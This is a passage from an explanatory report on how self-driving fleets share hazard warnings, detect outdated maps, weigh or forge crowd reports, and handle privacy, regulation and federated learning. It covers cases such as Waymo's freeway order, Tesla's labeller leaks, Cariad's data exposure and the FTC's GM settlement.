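Common EU rules might have encouraged carmakers to fit the radios. The European Commission adopted such rules in 2019, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, objected and the rules never took effect. The Commission held a first workshop on new rules in June 2025 and planned a supporting study for 2026, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

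### Notices of planned road works

Road authorities know about most planned closures before any car arrives. In the United States, the Department of Transportation supports a common format for publishing them, the Work Zone Data Exchange. An authority's feed can list each work zone's location, its start and end times, and which lanes are closed. It can also mark whether someone has verified those times, so a car's software could give less weight to an unverified date set months earlier. Authorities take part voluntarily, so the feeds don't cover every work zone.

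Neither Waymo nor Tesla appears to have said how far its cars rely on these feeds. Waymo has a strong reason to use them. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered the company off the state's freeways because of its cars' failures in construction zones. Waymo has advertised a job combining local authorities' data with its cars' observations, which suggests that it is at least working on this.

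EU countries had to make data on road works and closures available for the most important roads by the end of 2025. The European Commission found that most countries already reported that closure data was broadly available, though a few had none and most reported no checks on compliance.

Road operators are also developing cones and crash absorbers that can generate warnings. This could fix the main weakness of schedules, because the warning would start when the crew put out the cones and stop when they packed them away. It could also help a car that detects the cones but misinterprets them, provided its planning software responds to the warning by keeping the car out.

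### Why warnings are easier to share than footage or models

A warning about ice loses its value within hours, and a competitor can't build much with it. Footage of a rare event can be useful for training for years, and a trained driving model is the product itself. Companies also keep some hazard data to sell. *Data as a Service* (Kreischer, 2025) describes how Mercedes-Benz, which has more than 14 million connected cars, collects reports when its cars intervene to prevent a crash. It analyses the reports to find dangerous spots and offers the results through a dashboard or data feed.

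Liability gives companies another reason to hold back footage. Sharing a warning probably carries little legal risk, because the car that receives it still has to check the road. But footage of a near miss could help an injured person show that the company had known about a fault. If a company's car crashed while using a rival's driving model, the two companies could end up in court over who was responsible.

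Warnings are also easier to translate between systems than trained networks are. A network trained on Waymo's lidar can't simply run on Tesla's cameras, but a warning needs only a code, a position and a time. It takes up a few hundred bytes, whereas a Mercedes can generate more than 25 gigabytes of data an hour. Even simple data causes difficulties, and *Road operators united* (2026), a session at a transport congress that April, dealt with differences in definitions, quality standards and contracts that slow the use of vehicle data.

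Sharing footage also raises privacy concerns because it may show faces and number plates, whereas a warning can leave out who sent it. Mercedes says it asks for consent and shares no personalised data.

### Whether the law should require sharing

The best argument for compulsory sharing is that different companies' cars may make the same dangerous mistakes. If one company finds that its cars sometimes drive past school buses, the others could test for that fault before their own cars endanger a child. US recall reports already make some of this information public, but often weeks later, and only once a company or the regulator treats the problem as a defect.

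Companies also don't always share data voluntarily, even with their customers. According to UITP (2026), the international public transport association, European transport operators have spent millions of euros on extra sensors to collect data that the manufacturers' equipment already recorded. UITP wants the European Parliament to protect operators' existing legal right to that data. This is a narrower demand than making rivals share data with each other, because the operators own the vehicles.

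One objection to a duty to report is that it could punish the companies that look hardest for their mistakes. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school-bus event after its faulty 2025 release, and a company with weaker monitoring would have had nothing to report. Compulsory sharing could also discourage companies from investing in better sensors, since competitors would benefit without paying. And companies worried about penalties might report every doubtful event, which would make the useful warnings harder to find.

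A law can also fail if it isn't enforced. Few countries reported checking compliance with the EU's 2013 regulation. The European Commission suspects that companies share too little information partly because the regulation doesn't make their roles and obligations clear. The Commission expected to adopt a revision in the third quarter of 2026.

Safety ratings can push carmakers to share hazard warnings without a new law. Euro NCAP (2025) announced that its 2026 protocol makes sharing local hazard information a prerequisite for the safety rating, and that it accepts both cloud services and direct radio. Carmakers want good ratings because they help sell cars, but a robotaxi company that sells rides has less reason to care about them.

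A law that required companies to report only the type, place and time of a hazard, plus a short description of any serious mistake by the software, would avoid most of the objections about footage and trade secrets. It would also have to set a minimum standard for how companies look for mistakes. Otherwise, a company could comply fully and still send no warning after its car failed to recognise a closure sign and drove past it, as a Waymo did in Phoenix in April 2026.

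## Outdated, mistaken and forged reports

A company that receives a hazard report from its own car or a rival's has to decide whether to believe it and when to discard it. The report may be mistaken or forged, and even a correct one goes out of date when the road changes again.

### Noticing that a map is out of date

Change detection means using sensor data to tell when the stored map no longer matches the road. It is hard to study because real changes are rare and researchers can't predict where the next one will happen. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2021) released the first public collection of real examples, which they found by searching more than nine months of recordings from a self-driving fleet.

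The collection contains 1,043 drives in six American cities, averaging 54 seconds each. More than 200 include a real change to the lanes or a crosswalk, which three separate panels of reviewers identified, confirmed and described. Lambert and Hays left out cones and temporary closures, arguing that a car's own object detection should handle them. Waymo's freeway incidents are a reason to doubt that object detection is enough.

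The researchers had too few real changes to train on, so they saved them for testing and made artificial ones. They took drives with correct maps and altered the maps, for example by deleting a crosswalk or adding a bike lane. They then gave a neural network camera images and a drawing of the map from the same viewpoint, and it predicted whether the two matched. On artificial changes, the main networks scored between 84% and 92%, where guessing would score 50%. On real changes, the best score was 73%.

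One of their tests helps explain the drop. A network given only the map, with no view of the road, still scored 84% on artificial changes, but 54% on real ones. It had partly learned to spot signs of tampering, such as a lopsided crosswalk layout, rather than signs that a map was old. Three years later, *M3TR* (2024), a study of how to complete outdated maps, still called their dataset the largest public one of real map changes and still used artificial changes for training.

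Progress on the real changes has been slow. In a test on the crosswalk changes, *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 57.4%, compared with 54.1% for the original method. It caught 49% of the changes, up from 40%, but raised slightly more false alarms.

Lambert and Hays also measured how often maps go out of date. They divided each city into squares 30 metres wide. In Pittsburgh, lanes or crosswalks changed in about 7 in 1,000 squares within five months, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 in Palo Alto. About one in every 18,124 squares a car entered had changed, or roughly one every 340 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would enter changed squares about 12,000 times.

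### Correcting the map

After noticing a difference, the software also has to work out what to put on the map instead. According to *SceneEdited* (2025), a benchmark for updating three-dimensional city maps, change detectors often mark a rough area without giving the precise shape of what changed.

Two Chinese map companies have described how they do this on a national scale. *LDMapNet-U* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Baidu's self-driving cars roughly check for changes as they drive. Baidu's servers then collect images of the suspect stretch and turn them into a view from above. A neural network compares this view with the old map and labels each lane line as unchanged, added, deleted or changed in style. Images from one trip are enough for roads with up to three lanes. For wider roads, the servers combine images from several trips, probably because traffic hides more of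 the surface. Since April 2024, this system has helped Baidu update its lane maps weekly instead of quarterly in more than 360 cities.

AutoNavi, Alibaba's map company, now updates its maps hourly instead of weekly, according to *PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's system joins up roads inside junctions, finds where lanes merge or split, and marks where cars can drive. Staff used to check every result but now check between 3% and 7%, depending on the task, which has cut the yearly cost of manual work from about 41 million yuan to 2 million. In random samples over two months, at least 98% of the results were right on each task.

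These scores are much higher than those on the public dataset, but the task is easier because AutoNavi's system starts from road and lane shapes that earlier software has already drawn. Since it relies on those shapes, it can't correct the map for a change that no car has recorded. The company can process updates hourly, but the delay between a crew repainting a road and the map changing may be much longer. For merging lanes, the score measures only whether the reported places are right. In a separate test, the system missed about 4% of real merges. If 1.6% of the 2.3 million junctions it covers had a mistake, about 38,000 would be wrong.

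Combining several drives works better when the software accounts for how reliable each measurement is. In Du and colleagues' system, each car's software estimates how uncertain it is about every point on a lane line, and the server gives the more certain measurements more weight. On straight roads, the map's average precision reached 57.6 by the third round of drives, compared with 39.9 for the best method that used single drives. Without the weighting, it reached only 50.7. The test covered just 15 places. *CleanMAP* (2025) describes a stricter approach, in which the server merges only local maps with high confidence scores.

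### How much to believe one report

Even a good detector produces mostly false reports if what it detects is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 road segments has a new closure. Cars report 90% of the closures they pass, and they wrongly report a closure on 2% of open segments. Out of 100,000 segments, 100 are closed and 99,900 are open. The cars correctly report 90 closures and wrongly report 1,998, so a single report has only about a 4% chance of being right.

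More reports help quickly if the cars' errors are independent. Each one multiplies the odds of a closure by 0.90/0.02, or 45, so after n reports

odds of a closure = (1/999) × 45ⁿ

Confidence rises to 67% after two reports and 99% after three. When a car passes without reporting anything, the odds that the hazard exists are multiplied by 0.10/0.98, or about a tenth. If the second car reports nothing, confidence falls from 4% to 0.5%.

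The error rates in this example are similar to those Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues assumed for cameras detecting traffic signs, but they are optimistic for map changes. The best network in the 2021 study caught 72% of visible changes and raised a false alarm in 26% of unchanged scenes, so each of its reports would multiply the odds of a real change by less than 3. At the measured rate of one changed square in 18,124, that network would need 15 reports in a row to reach 99% confidence, compared with four for the detector in the example.

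However, cars from one fleet can make the same mistakes. For example, on 1% of open segments, the software might mistake a permanent feature, such as a row of striped posts beside the lane, for a closure. Every passing car would then report a closure there. Elsewhere, false reports would be random, and the overall false-report rate would still be 2%.

| Reports in a row | Confidence if errors are independent | Confidence if half the false reports come from lookalikes |
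|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 67% | 7% |
| 3 | 99% | 7% |

The second report rules out most random errors. That leaves either a real closure or something the fleet's cars mistake for one, and both produce the same reports, so a hundred more cars from the same fleet wouldn't settle it. One report from a source with the same error rates but different weaknesses, such as another company's car with lidar or a road authority's list of closures, would raise confidence in the closure from 7% to 78%. If the cause was a shadow, reports from the same fleet at other times of day could also help somewhat, because the shadow moves.

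### What waiting costs

On a road with two reporting cars a day, three cars take a day and a half on average to pass, compared with about 22 minutes on a road with 200 a day. The wait for three reports is longer if any of those cars misses the closure, which happens 27% of the time. An overnight closure on the quiet road will usually be over before the third car arrives, so requiring three reports protects almost nobody there.

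The system that Badibanga Kalenda and colleagues simulated makes more use of each pass. When one car reports a change, the server sends a "job request" to every car entering that part of the map, and those cars upload their observations until there is enough evidence to update it. In their simulation of 33 traffic signs along 1.2 kilometres of road, a score that penalises both missed and false signs rose from about 0.75 with five cars to about 0.95 with more than 25. They concluded that around 30 journeys by different cars were enough for a good map of the signs. The busy road would supply those in under four hours and the quiet one in 15 days.

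The server also has to work out which reports describe the same object. Several signs often share a pole, and software that grouped reports by position alone merged different signs into one. Sorting the reports by sign type before grouping them raised the best method's score from 0.71 to 0.91.

### Deciding when to forget

*Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) proposed the persistence filter, a method for deciding how long to keep an entry on the map. It uses both the time since the last visit and what each visit found. A fixed expiry time, like those in Europe's radio warnings, ignores whether anyone has looked. One failure to detect the hazard is not enough reason to delete the entry, because detectors miss things.

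The filter keeps a belief, between 0 and 1, that a feature still exists. In its simplest version, the feature is equally likely to disappear at any moment, and the belief halves after each half-life, h, without a visit:

belief after time t = earlier belief × 2^(−t/h)

When a car passes, the filter updates the probability that the feature is still there, as in the closure example. Detecting the feature multiplies the odds by 45, and failing to detect it divides them by about 10. When the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the software removes the feature from the map.

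The filter treats a kerb differently from a cone because they have different half-lives. The half-lives below are invented, and each feature starts with a belief of almost 100%.

| Feature | Half-life | After a day with no visits | After one car then fails to detect it | After three cars in a row fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 6 hours | 6% | 0.7% | Almost 0% |
| Pothole | 30 days | 98% | 81% | 4% |
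| Kerb | 20 years | 99.99% | 99.9% | 92% |

The memory of the cone has mostly faded before any car checks for it. The pothole stays in memory until several cars fail to find it, which is appropriate because a crew will eventually fill it, but probably not that night. Even after three failed detections, it is more likely that the detector missed the kerb than that someone removed it.

Potholes are probably the hardest of the three to handle, because rain or a parked car can hide them. If the detector finds the pothole on Mill Street only half the time, one failure lowers the belief from 98% to just 96%, and the map will keep the hole long after a crew has filled it. Failures, like false reports, can also share a cause. A van parked over the hole all morning will hide it from every car, so the software should count a failure only when the sensors had a clear view of the spot. Lambert and Hays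 similarly used lidar to leave out parts of the map hidden behind other objects.

Engineers can learn the half-lives from data on each type of feature. Those who know very little can use a general version from Rosen and colleagues, which allows for lifetimes from seconds to decades. In that version, the longer a feature has already lasted, the longer it is likely to remain. This makes sense for cones, since one that has stood in the same place for two months probably belongs to a long project.

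Rosen and colleagues tested the filter only in simulation, comparing it with a simple rule that always accepts the latest observation. When the detector had a 10% chance of missing a feature that was there and a 10% chance of reporting one that was gone, the filter made fewer wrong removals and detected more of the features that had gone. But in some cases where the detector rarely made mistakes and visits were far apart, the simple rule's estimates were closer to the truth over time, because the filter lowered the probability it gave to features that were still there.

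Nobre, Heckman and colleagues later extended the method by linking its estimates for neighbouring features, because things that are close together often last for similar lengths of time. A crew usually collects a whole row of cones at once, so a car that finds the first five gone has good evidence that the sixth is gone too. *Long-Term Visual Simultaneous Localization and Mapping* (Deng, 2023) used the filter to sort map points into static, semistatic and dynamic, and removed the dynamic ones.

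### Forged reports

In February 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a small red handcart holding 99 second-hand phones through Berlin at walking pace. The phones were sending their positions to Google, and Google Maps then showed a traffic jam on one of the main bridges over the Spree, according to The Guardian's *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020). Android Authority reported that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. Turning a street from green to red on the map could send real drivers another way, according to the Japan Media Arts Festival's *24th Art Division Social Impact Award*.

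The phones accurately reported that they were on the bridge and moving slowly, but Google's software mistakenly treated each one as a vehicle. Checking the phones' identities or positions would not have revealed the error. A camera on a single passing car could have shown that the road was clear.

Other reports can be forged without a car on the road. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, studied fake Waze users that existed only as software. They ran their tests on empty roads, mostly in the early morning, and stopped if a real user came near. One fake user could report an accident that hadn't happened, and a group of fake cars could keep a false jam on the map by outnumbering real ones. Some of the false events also appeared on Google Maps, which took them from Waze without checking, so a driver who looked at both maps might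 have mistaken the second for independent evidence. Waze may have fixed these weaknesses since.

Companies' most basic defence is to sign each message with a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The receiver can then confirm which registered device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. This blocks messages from unregistered devices, but a registered device can still send false ones. Waymo has an advantage because it owns all its cars, while a service that accepts reports from anyone with a phone has to assume that some are fake.

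A second defence is to count independent sources instead of messages. If Google had known that one person was carrying all 99 phones, it could have treated them as one slow traveller. Wang and colleagues proposed a way to find groups of fake users controlled by one person. When two devices are physically close, they create an authenticated record of the encounter. Real phones come near many others over time, and these records join them into a large network. Fake users that exist only in software can't come near other devices, so they can connect to that network only through the few real phones their owner has. A large cluster connected to the network by only a few links is therefore suspicious. The method worked well in the researchers' simulations, but it depends on many people taking part, and records of who was near whom are sensitive.

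The third defence is the car's own sensors. A car that receives a false report of a lane closure can slow down, see that the lane is open and tell the server. But if a false report closes the whole street and cars stop driving there, none of them can check it. Sensors also can't help if someone puts real cones across a street as a prank, because the cars will correctly report the cones. Only the road authority can confirm that no crew closed the road.

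### False hazards and false all-clears

Wrongly clearing a closure is usually much more dangerous than wrongly reporting one. If it is 100 times as harmful, the fleet should avoid a road whenever the chance of a closure is above 1 in 101, or about 1%. The chance after a single report is 4%, so one report is enough for the fleet to avoid the road.

By the same reasoning, the fleet should keep a closure on the map until the chance that it still exists falls below 1%. With a half-life of six hours, this takes about 40 hours if no car checks. But if two cars check after 12 hours and both find the road open, the chance drops to 0.3% immediately. It can therefore be worth sending an empty car to check, as Waymo's patent on sharing road events proposes.

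Such a cautious rule also makes forgery easy, since one false report could close a street to the whole fleet. A company can avoid this by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. An unconfirmed report from an unknown source might only make the next car slow down and check, while closing the street would take a report from a trusted source or several independent reports. The company should mark a hazard that could injure someone as cleared only after a car with a clear view of the spot, or the crew that closed the road, confirms that it is gone.

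False hazards can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there may be hit from behind, and drivers who get too many false warnings may start to ignore real ones. Usually, though, a car can correct a false report as it approaches the reported hazard's location.

The danger of a false all-clear depends on how the car uses it. If a closure is missing from the map, the car is no worse off than without a shared memory, because its sensors can still detect the cones. The danger is much greater if an entry makes the car disregard its sensors. Tesla's 2016 list of harmless radar objects, for example, could have led a car to ignore the radar signal from a truck parked under a listed sign.

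## Privacy costs of collecting fleet data, and training that keeps footage in the car

A company can judge a hazard report better if it knows which car sent the report, because it can count how many cars reported the same hazard and give less weight to cars whose reports have often been wrong. But the company then also knows where each car was and when. Training footage raises a further privacy problem because it shows people who never bought the car or ordered the ride.

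### What leaves the car, and whom it concerns

By default, a Tesla processes its camera images without sending them anywhere, according to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, last updated in February 2026. After a collision or an airbag deployment, the car automatically sends clips of up to 30 seconds, linked to its vehicle identification number. It also sends clips of up to 30 seconds for fleet learning, but only if the owner has agreed to share data, and Tesla says it does not link these clips to the owner or the car.

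A separate switch controls road-segment data, the location information used for real-time traffic and some routing features. Tesla may share this data with partners, without the owner's account or vehicle number, even when the owner isn't using a feature that needs it.

Owners can turn off both kinds of sharing on the touchscreen. To stop all data collection, an owner has to ask Tesla to disconnect the car. This ends over-the-air updates, and the car no longer receives anything learned from the fleet. Tesla also warns that the car could suffer serious damage because the company can no longer alert the owner to faults.

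Tesla also says it does not keep a history of where an owner has been. It wrote this before releasing version 15, whose parking history may be sent outside the car.

Waymo's riders have fewer choices. Its privacy policy, updated in August, lists the data it collects, including each trip's route, start and end, and cabin video (Waymo, 2026). Waymo records sound in the cabin only during support calls or when a rider turns on the microphones. It also works out which places a rider visits often. It keeps the trip history for as long as the account is active, and may keep some information for other purposes, such as improving its products.

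The exterior cameras film people outside the car. Waymo uses this footage to make maps and to test and improve its cars, and acknowledges that the footage may include faces and number plates. People in Britain can ask for a copy or for deletion, but Waymo says it needs a precise place, date and time, which few pedestrians note when a taxi passes them. It responds to requests for a copy with about 30 seconds of blurred video.

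Mobileye's compact uploads contain much less about people. Mobileye's (2025) notice for devices fitted to existing business vehicles says the devices record road features, potholes, cracks, objects on the road, the number of pedestrians and some details of how the vehicle is moving. Each upload carries the device's identifier, which Mobileye deletes within a few days. If Mobileye also wants a picture, the device hides faces and license plates before sending it. These promises don't cover cars with Mobileye's technology built in at the factory.

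Mobileye's test vehicles record ordinary video. According to Mobileye's *Privacy Notice concerning Personal Information contained within Road Clips* (2025), the company keeps the clips for as long as they are useful and sends some to outside contractors for labelling. It has no way to search them for a particular person or car. This protects people from anyone at Mobileye who might look them up, but it also means the company usually can't find someone's clip to delete it.

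| What leaves the car | Example | Whom it concerns | Choice they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video clips | Tesla's fleet-learning clips | Mostly people outside the car, and the owner's home | The owner must opt in; nobody asks the others |
| Location traces | Waymo's trip routes | The rider | They come with the ride |
| Map fragments | Mobileye's road data | The driver, while the device identifier lasts | Uploads need an activated connection |
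| Parking and route history | Tesla's version 15, if it leaves the car | The owner and anyone who shares the car | Unclear |

### Recordings, locations and driving scores that went astray

Stecklow, Cunningham and Jin (2023) reported in *Tesla workers shared sensitive images recorded by customer cars* that groups of Tesla employees shared customers' recordings on an internal messaging system between 2019 and 2022. The Reuters report drew on interviews with nine former employees. One described a video of a naked man approaching a car. Another said a video of a Tesla hitting a child on a bicycle in 2021 spread around an office in San Mateo, California. Tesla had told customers that recordings were anonymous, but seven former employees said their software could show where a clip was recorded.

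This case came directly from fleet learning. Many of the people involved were labellers, who marked objects in training clips, and their work sometimes required them to look into strangers' homes. When Teslas had trouble backing out of garages because of shadows and garden hoses, Tesla asked labellers to identify objects in videos recorded inside customers' garages.

Reuters could not obtain any of the shared images or establish how widespread the practice was. It contacted more than 300 former employees, and more than a dozen agreed to answer questions. Some of those contacted said they had seen sharing only for legitimate work. The report is therefore good evidence that the sharing happened but poor evidence of how often. A Tesla owner sued the next day (Mollman, 2023, *A Tesla owner is suing the carmaker for alleged privacy violations*). A week later, two US senators asked Musk whether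 Tesla's executives had known (Markey and Blumenthal, 2023, *Letter to Tesla on Vehicle Camera Recordings*).

By then Tesla had stopped taking video from cars that were switched off. It had also automated more of its labelling, so people probably watch a smaller share of the clips. But a company still needs someone to look at the recording to find out why its software failed.

Volkswagen's software subsidiary, Cariad, stored data from about 800,000 electric cars, including location data, on Amazon's servers, where outsiders could reach it. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, learned of this from a whistleblower and told Cariad on November 26, 2024, according to Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks*. Heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reports that the keys to the storage were in a copy of a program's memory that had been left accessible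 by mistake.

For about 460,000 of the cars, the positions were precise enough to reveal a lot about the driver's life. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that positions from Volkswagen and Seat models were accurate to 10 centimetres, while those from Audi and Skoda models were accurate only to about six miles. Anyone with the precise records could have seen whose car regularly stopped at an addiction clinic or outside an intelligence agency. Journalists at Der Spiegel could track more than 30 Hamburg police cars. Cariad fixed the security flaw within hours and said it had no sign that anyone besides the club had used the data.

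Cariad had collected the data to improve batteries and their software. That resembles fleet learning, since it used many cars' data to improve all of them, but it wasn't meant to improve their driving. The security researcher Flüpke objected that battery safety doesn't require location data, according to teiss' *Volkswagen faces scrutiny over massive data breach*. A shared map of potholes does require it, and a position precise enough for steering around a hole is also precise enough to show whose driveway a car is in.

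In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors (GM) and its OnStar subsidiary of collecting and selling precise location and driving behaviour data from millions of vehicles without properly telling drivers or getting their consent. Insurers could use such data to set rates. The FTC said GM had used a misleading sign-up process for Smart Driver, a feature that recorded how people drove.

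The FTC finalized its settlement with GM on January 14, 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The settlement bars GM for five years from giving drivers' locations or driving behaviour to consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for insurers and lenders. According to the FTC, GM must also get drivers' express consent, with some exceptions, before collecting, using or sharing data from their cars for 20 years. It must let any US consumer request a copy of their data or its deletion, and let drivers switch off precise location tracking where the car allows it.

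The FTC's complaint was about selling data, not fleet learning. But the consent rule applies to any use of the data, so GM would have to follow it to train driving software on the same records. A deletion request would then be harder to satisfy, because GM could delete a driver's trips from its database but not from a trained network's weights.

### Why removing the name is not enough

Companies often say they remove the owner's name and vehicle number from location data. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues showed why this gives weak protection. They studied 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people, with each position recorded only by the hour and to the nearest phone mast. Four randomly chosen points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of the people.

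Making the data coarser helped surprisingly little. The share of people who could be singled out fell roughly as the tenth root of the resolution. If each recorded area becomes ten times larger, the share is multiplied by about

10^(−0.1) ≈ 0.79

so it falls by only about a fifth.

A daily trip from home to work shows why so few points are enough. Suppose a city has a million cars. Forty of them spend the night on the same block of Mill Street, and 500 spend the day at the same business park. If where people live had no connection with where they work, the number of cars expected to do both by chance would be

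40 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.02

A car that does both is therefore almost certainly the only one. (People do tend to work near home, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be 50 times higher before anyone could expect even one match.)

With positions as coarse as those from the Audis and Skodas, the same two points reveal much less. If 100,000 cars spend the night in the home area and 150,000 spend the day in the work area, about 15,000 would do both. But each further habit narrows the group. If one in 20 of those cars is in a certain district on Thursday evenings, 750 remain. If one in 100 of those drives to a particular town on Sundays, seven or eight remain, and a dental appointment in another district could easily leave only one car.

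De Montjoye and colleagues singled out individual traces but did not name the people behind them. Naming a car's driver takes one more step, which is often easy. The place where the car is parked overnight gives an address, and a neighbour, a property register or an old social-media post can supply the name. Whoever makes the link can then see the rest of the trace, including where the car goes on Thursday evenings.

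### What the usual remedies leave behind

Location data can still reveal an owner's home after a company trims the ends of trips, the parts that show home and work. Suppose the software deletes every position within 300 metres of the owner's house. The car leaves in different directions on different days, so the trimmed traces begin at different points, all 300 metres from the house. Only one circle passes through any three of these points, and the house is at its centre. A company can prevent this by deleting a fixed area that contains the house but isn't centred on it, though on a country lane there may be only one house in the area.

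Trimming also removes the information that some fleet operators want most. If Tesla deleted the last 300 metres of every trip, version 15 could not learn the usual way into a hospital's car park.

Combining trips can keep that information, because a map needs to show only which entrance most cars used. Tesla could then delete the separate trips. To stop the total from exposing one person, it could publish an entrance only after at least ten different cars had used it. This works well for a hospital, but on a lane used each week by just one participating car, the count would never reach ten and the map would have nothing to show. Each observation also reveals the most about one driver on roads like this, where a shared memory has the fewest observations.

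To count different cars, the server has to recognise a car that has reported before. Mobileye deletes a device's identifier within a few days, which is long enough to count ten vehicles on a busy road. On the lane, however, five reports over five weeks could come from five vehicles or from one that passed five times. Once the identifiers are deleted, the server can't distinguish between these cases. Keeping them for months would solve the problem, but it would also give Mobileye a record of each vehicle's movements.

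Blurring faces and number plates deals with the most obvious problem in video. But software that blurs has to find the face in every frame. If it misses 1% of frames at random and a pedestrian is visible in 100 of them, the chance that at least one frame shows the face clearly is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, blurring tends to miss poorly lit or distant faces rather than faces at random. People also find these faces harder to recognise, so the danger is smaller than this figure suggests. Even perfect blurring leaves the clothes, the house, the dog and the time of day, which may be enough for a neighbour to recognise the person. Blurring can also remove useful information, since the direction in which a pedestrian is looking helps to predict whether they will step into the road.

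Processing data in the car avoids most of these privacy risks because the car sends a finding instead of footage. A car could report "pothole, Mill Street, left wheel track, 8 a.m." and delete the video. Nobody could then check the finding, which is also a weakness of Mobileye's summaries. A car that reports 50 road features during a trip has also sent 50 places and times. If those reports share an identifier, they form a trace as revealing as any other. Mobileye keeps each piece of road data separate so that nobody can reassemble the journey. De Montjoye's result suggests that this separation, together with deleting identifiers early, matters more than removing the driver's name.

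### Rules in Europe, China and the United States

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects anyone a car films, not just its owner. A company needs a legal basis for using the data. Waymo and Mobileye both rely on "legitimate interests" for exterior video used in development, which means they don't need each pedestrian's consent but must weigh their own interests against those of the people filmed. They must also tell people about the filming, so Mobileye puts stickers on its test vehicles.

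The data protection authority of Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen 1.1 million euros for breaching these duties under European law, according to LfD Niedersachsen's *1,1 Millionen Euro Bußgeld gegen Volkswagen* (2022). In 2019 Austrian police had stopped one of the company's test cars near Salzburg after noticing unusual attachments, which turned out to be cameras. The car was recording traffic to train and test a crash-avoidance system, but someone had forgotten to attach the magnetic signs that inform other road users. Volkswagen also had no data-processing contract with the firm that carried out the drives, and had not assessed the privacy risks in advance. The authority did not object to the filming itself, partly because the system was meant to prevent accidents.

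Companies may send European footage outside the EU if they use an approved arrangement. Waymo sends data to the United States under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and Tesla uses standard contracts that the European Commission has approved. These rules may change, because the Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. The amendments were still under discussion when the German authority LfD Niedersachsen wrote its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025*.

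Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also given people who use connected products a right to the data those products generate. Tesla lets owners obtain their data or send it to another company. But according to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, the recipient may not use it to develop products that compete with Tesla's. An owner could therefore send a record of rough roads to a repair service, but a rival couldn't build a training set from data that Tesla owners sent it.

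China's rules on car data, in force since October 2021, favour processing data in the car and make non-collection the default. A company that has to record people outside the car for safety and cannot get their consent must make them anonymous, for instance by blurring faces, before sending the recording out of the car. The rules class exterior video that shows faces or number plates as "important data". Companies must store such data in China and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Separate mapping rules treat a car's collection of road images and coordinates as surveying, which foreign companies can do only through a licensed Chinese partner.

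Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send training video out of the country, while the American government would not let it train its driving model in China. That helps explain why, as Elluswamy said, Tesla had no Chinese data when it first released its software there.

In the United States, a driver's rights depend largely on the state. Waymo's policy cites laws in California, Texas and Virginia, and generally lets residents covered by such laws ask to see, correct or delete their data, within limits. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, as it did with GM, but an order like GM's binds only the company it names. A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts transfers of bulk personal data to China and several other countries. The rule applies to precise location data from about 1,000 or more American devices, a threshold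 that any sizeable fleet exceeds.

The EU restricts exports of road data mainly to protect the people recorded in it, whereas China and the United States also treat the data as a matter of national security. Under China's mapping rules, a foreign carmaker might need a local partner even to collect a pothole's coordinates, which are harmless in most places.

### Training without uploading the footage

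Federated learning offers a way to train a shared network while each car keeps its own recordings. McMahan and colleagues at Google set out the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). A server sends every car the same weights. Each car trains for a while on its own data and returns the resulting change in the weights. The server then averages the changes, giving more influence to cars with more examples:

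new weights = old weights + (n₁/n) × Δ₁ + (n₂/n) × Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n) × Δ_K

Here K is the number of cars, Δ₁ is the change from the first car, n₁ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all the cars.

Consider one round with three cars and a network with a single weight, which starts at 0.50.

| Car | Examples | Weight after local training | Change | Share of examples | Contribution |
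|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0.1 | +0.01 |
| B | 300 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| C | 600 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 0.6 | +0.03 |

The contributions add up to +0.01, so the server sends the new weight, 0.51, to all three cars for the next round. Cars A and B changed the weight in opposite directions, perhaps because one drives in snow and the other in a desert city, so their changes mostly cancelled out. This is a common problem in federated learning. When the cars' data differ a lot, more training in each car between rounds can pull the shared network in conflicting directions.

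The method doesn't always reduce the amount of data a car has to upload. A network with 100 million weights, stored at four bytes each, produces a 400-megabyte update. Tesla describes its clips as several megabytes each. At 5 megabytes a clip, one uncompressed update would use as much data as 80 clips, and training needs many rounds of updates. Compression can make the updates considerably smaller, but somewhat less precise.

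Labels are a bigger obstacle to training in the car. A car can learn to imitate its driver without extra labels, but to learn to recognise potholes, it needs a person or another network to mark them, and that network may be too large to run in the car. If the footage never leaves the car, the company also can't check whether a label was wrong or whether the trigger that selects footage was saving shadows instead of potholes.

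### What an update can reveal

Keeping the footage in the car doesn't guarantee that it stays private, because the update depends on the footage. The simplest case shows how much can leak. Suppose a network has one output,

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

where x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of two pixels, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and b is a constant that training also adjusts. Let d be the rate at which the error changes with y. The gradient for w₁ is then d × x₁, the gradient for w₂ is d × x₂, and the gradient for b is just d.

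If a car trains on one two-pixel image and sends the server gradients of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.50, the server can divide the first two by the third. This gives 0.2 and 0.9, the exact pixel values, so the server can recover the image even though the car never sent it.

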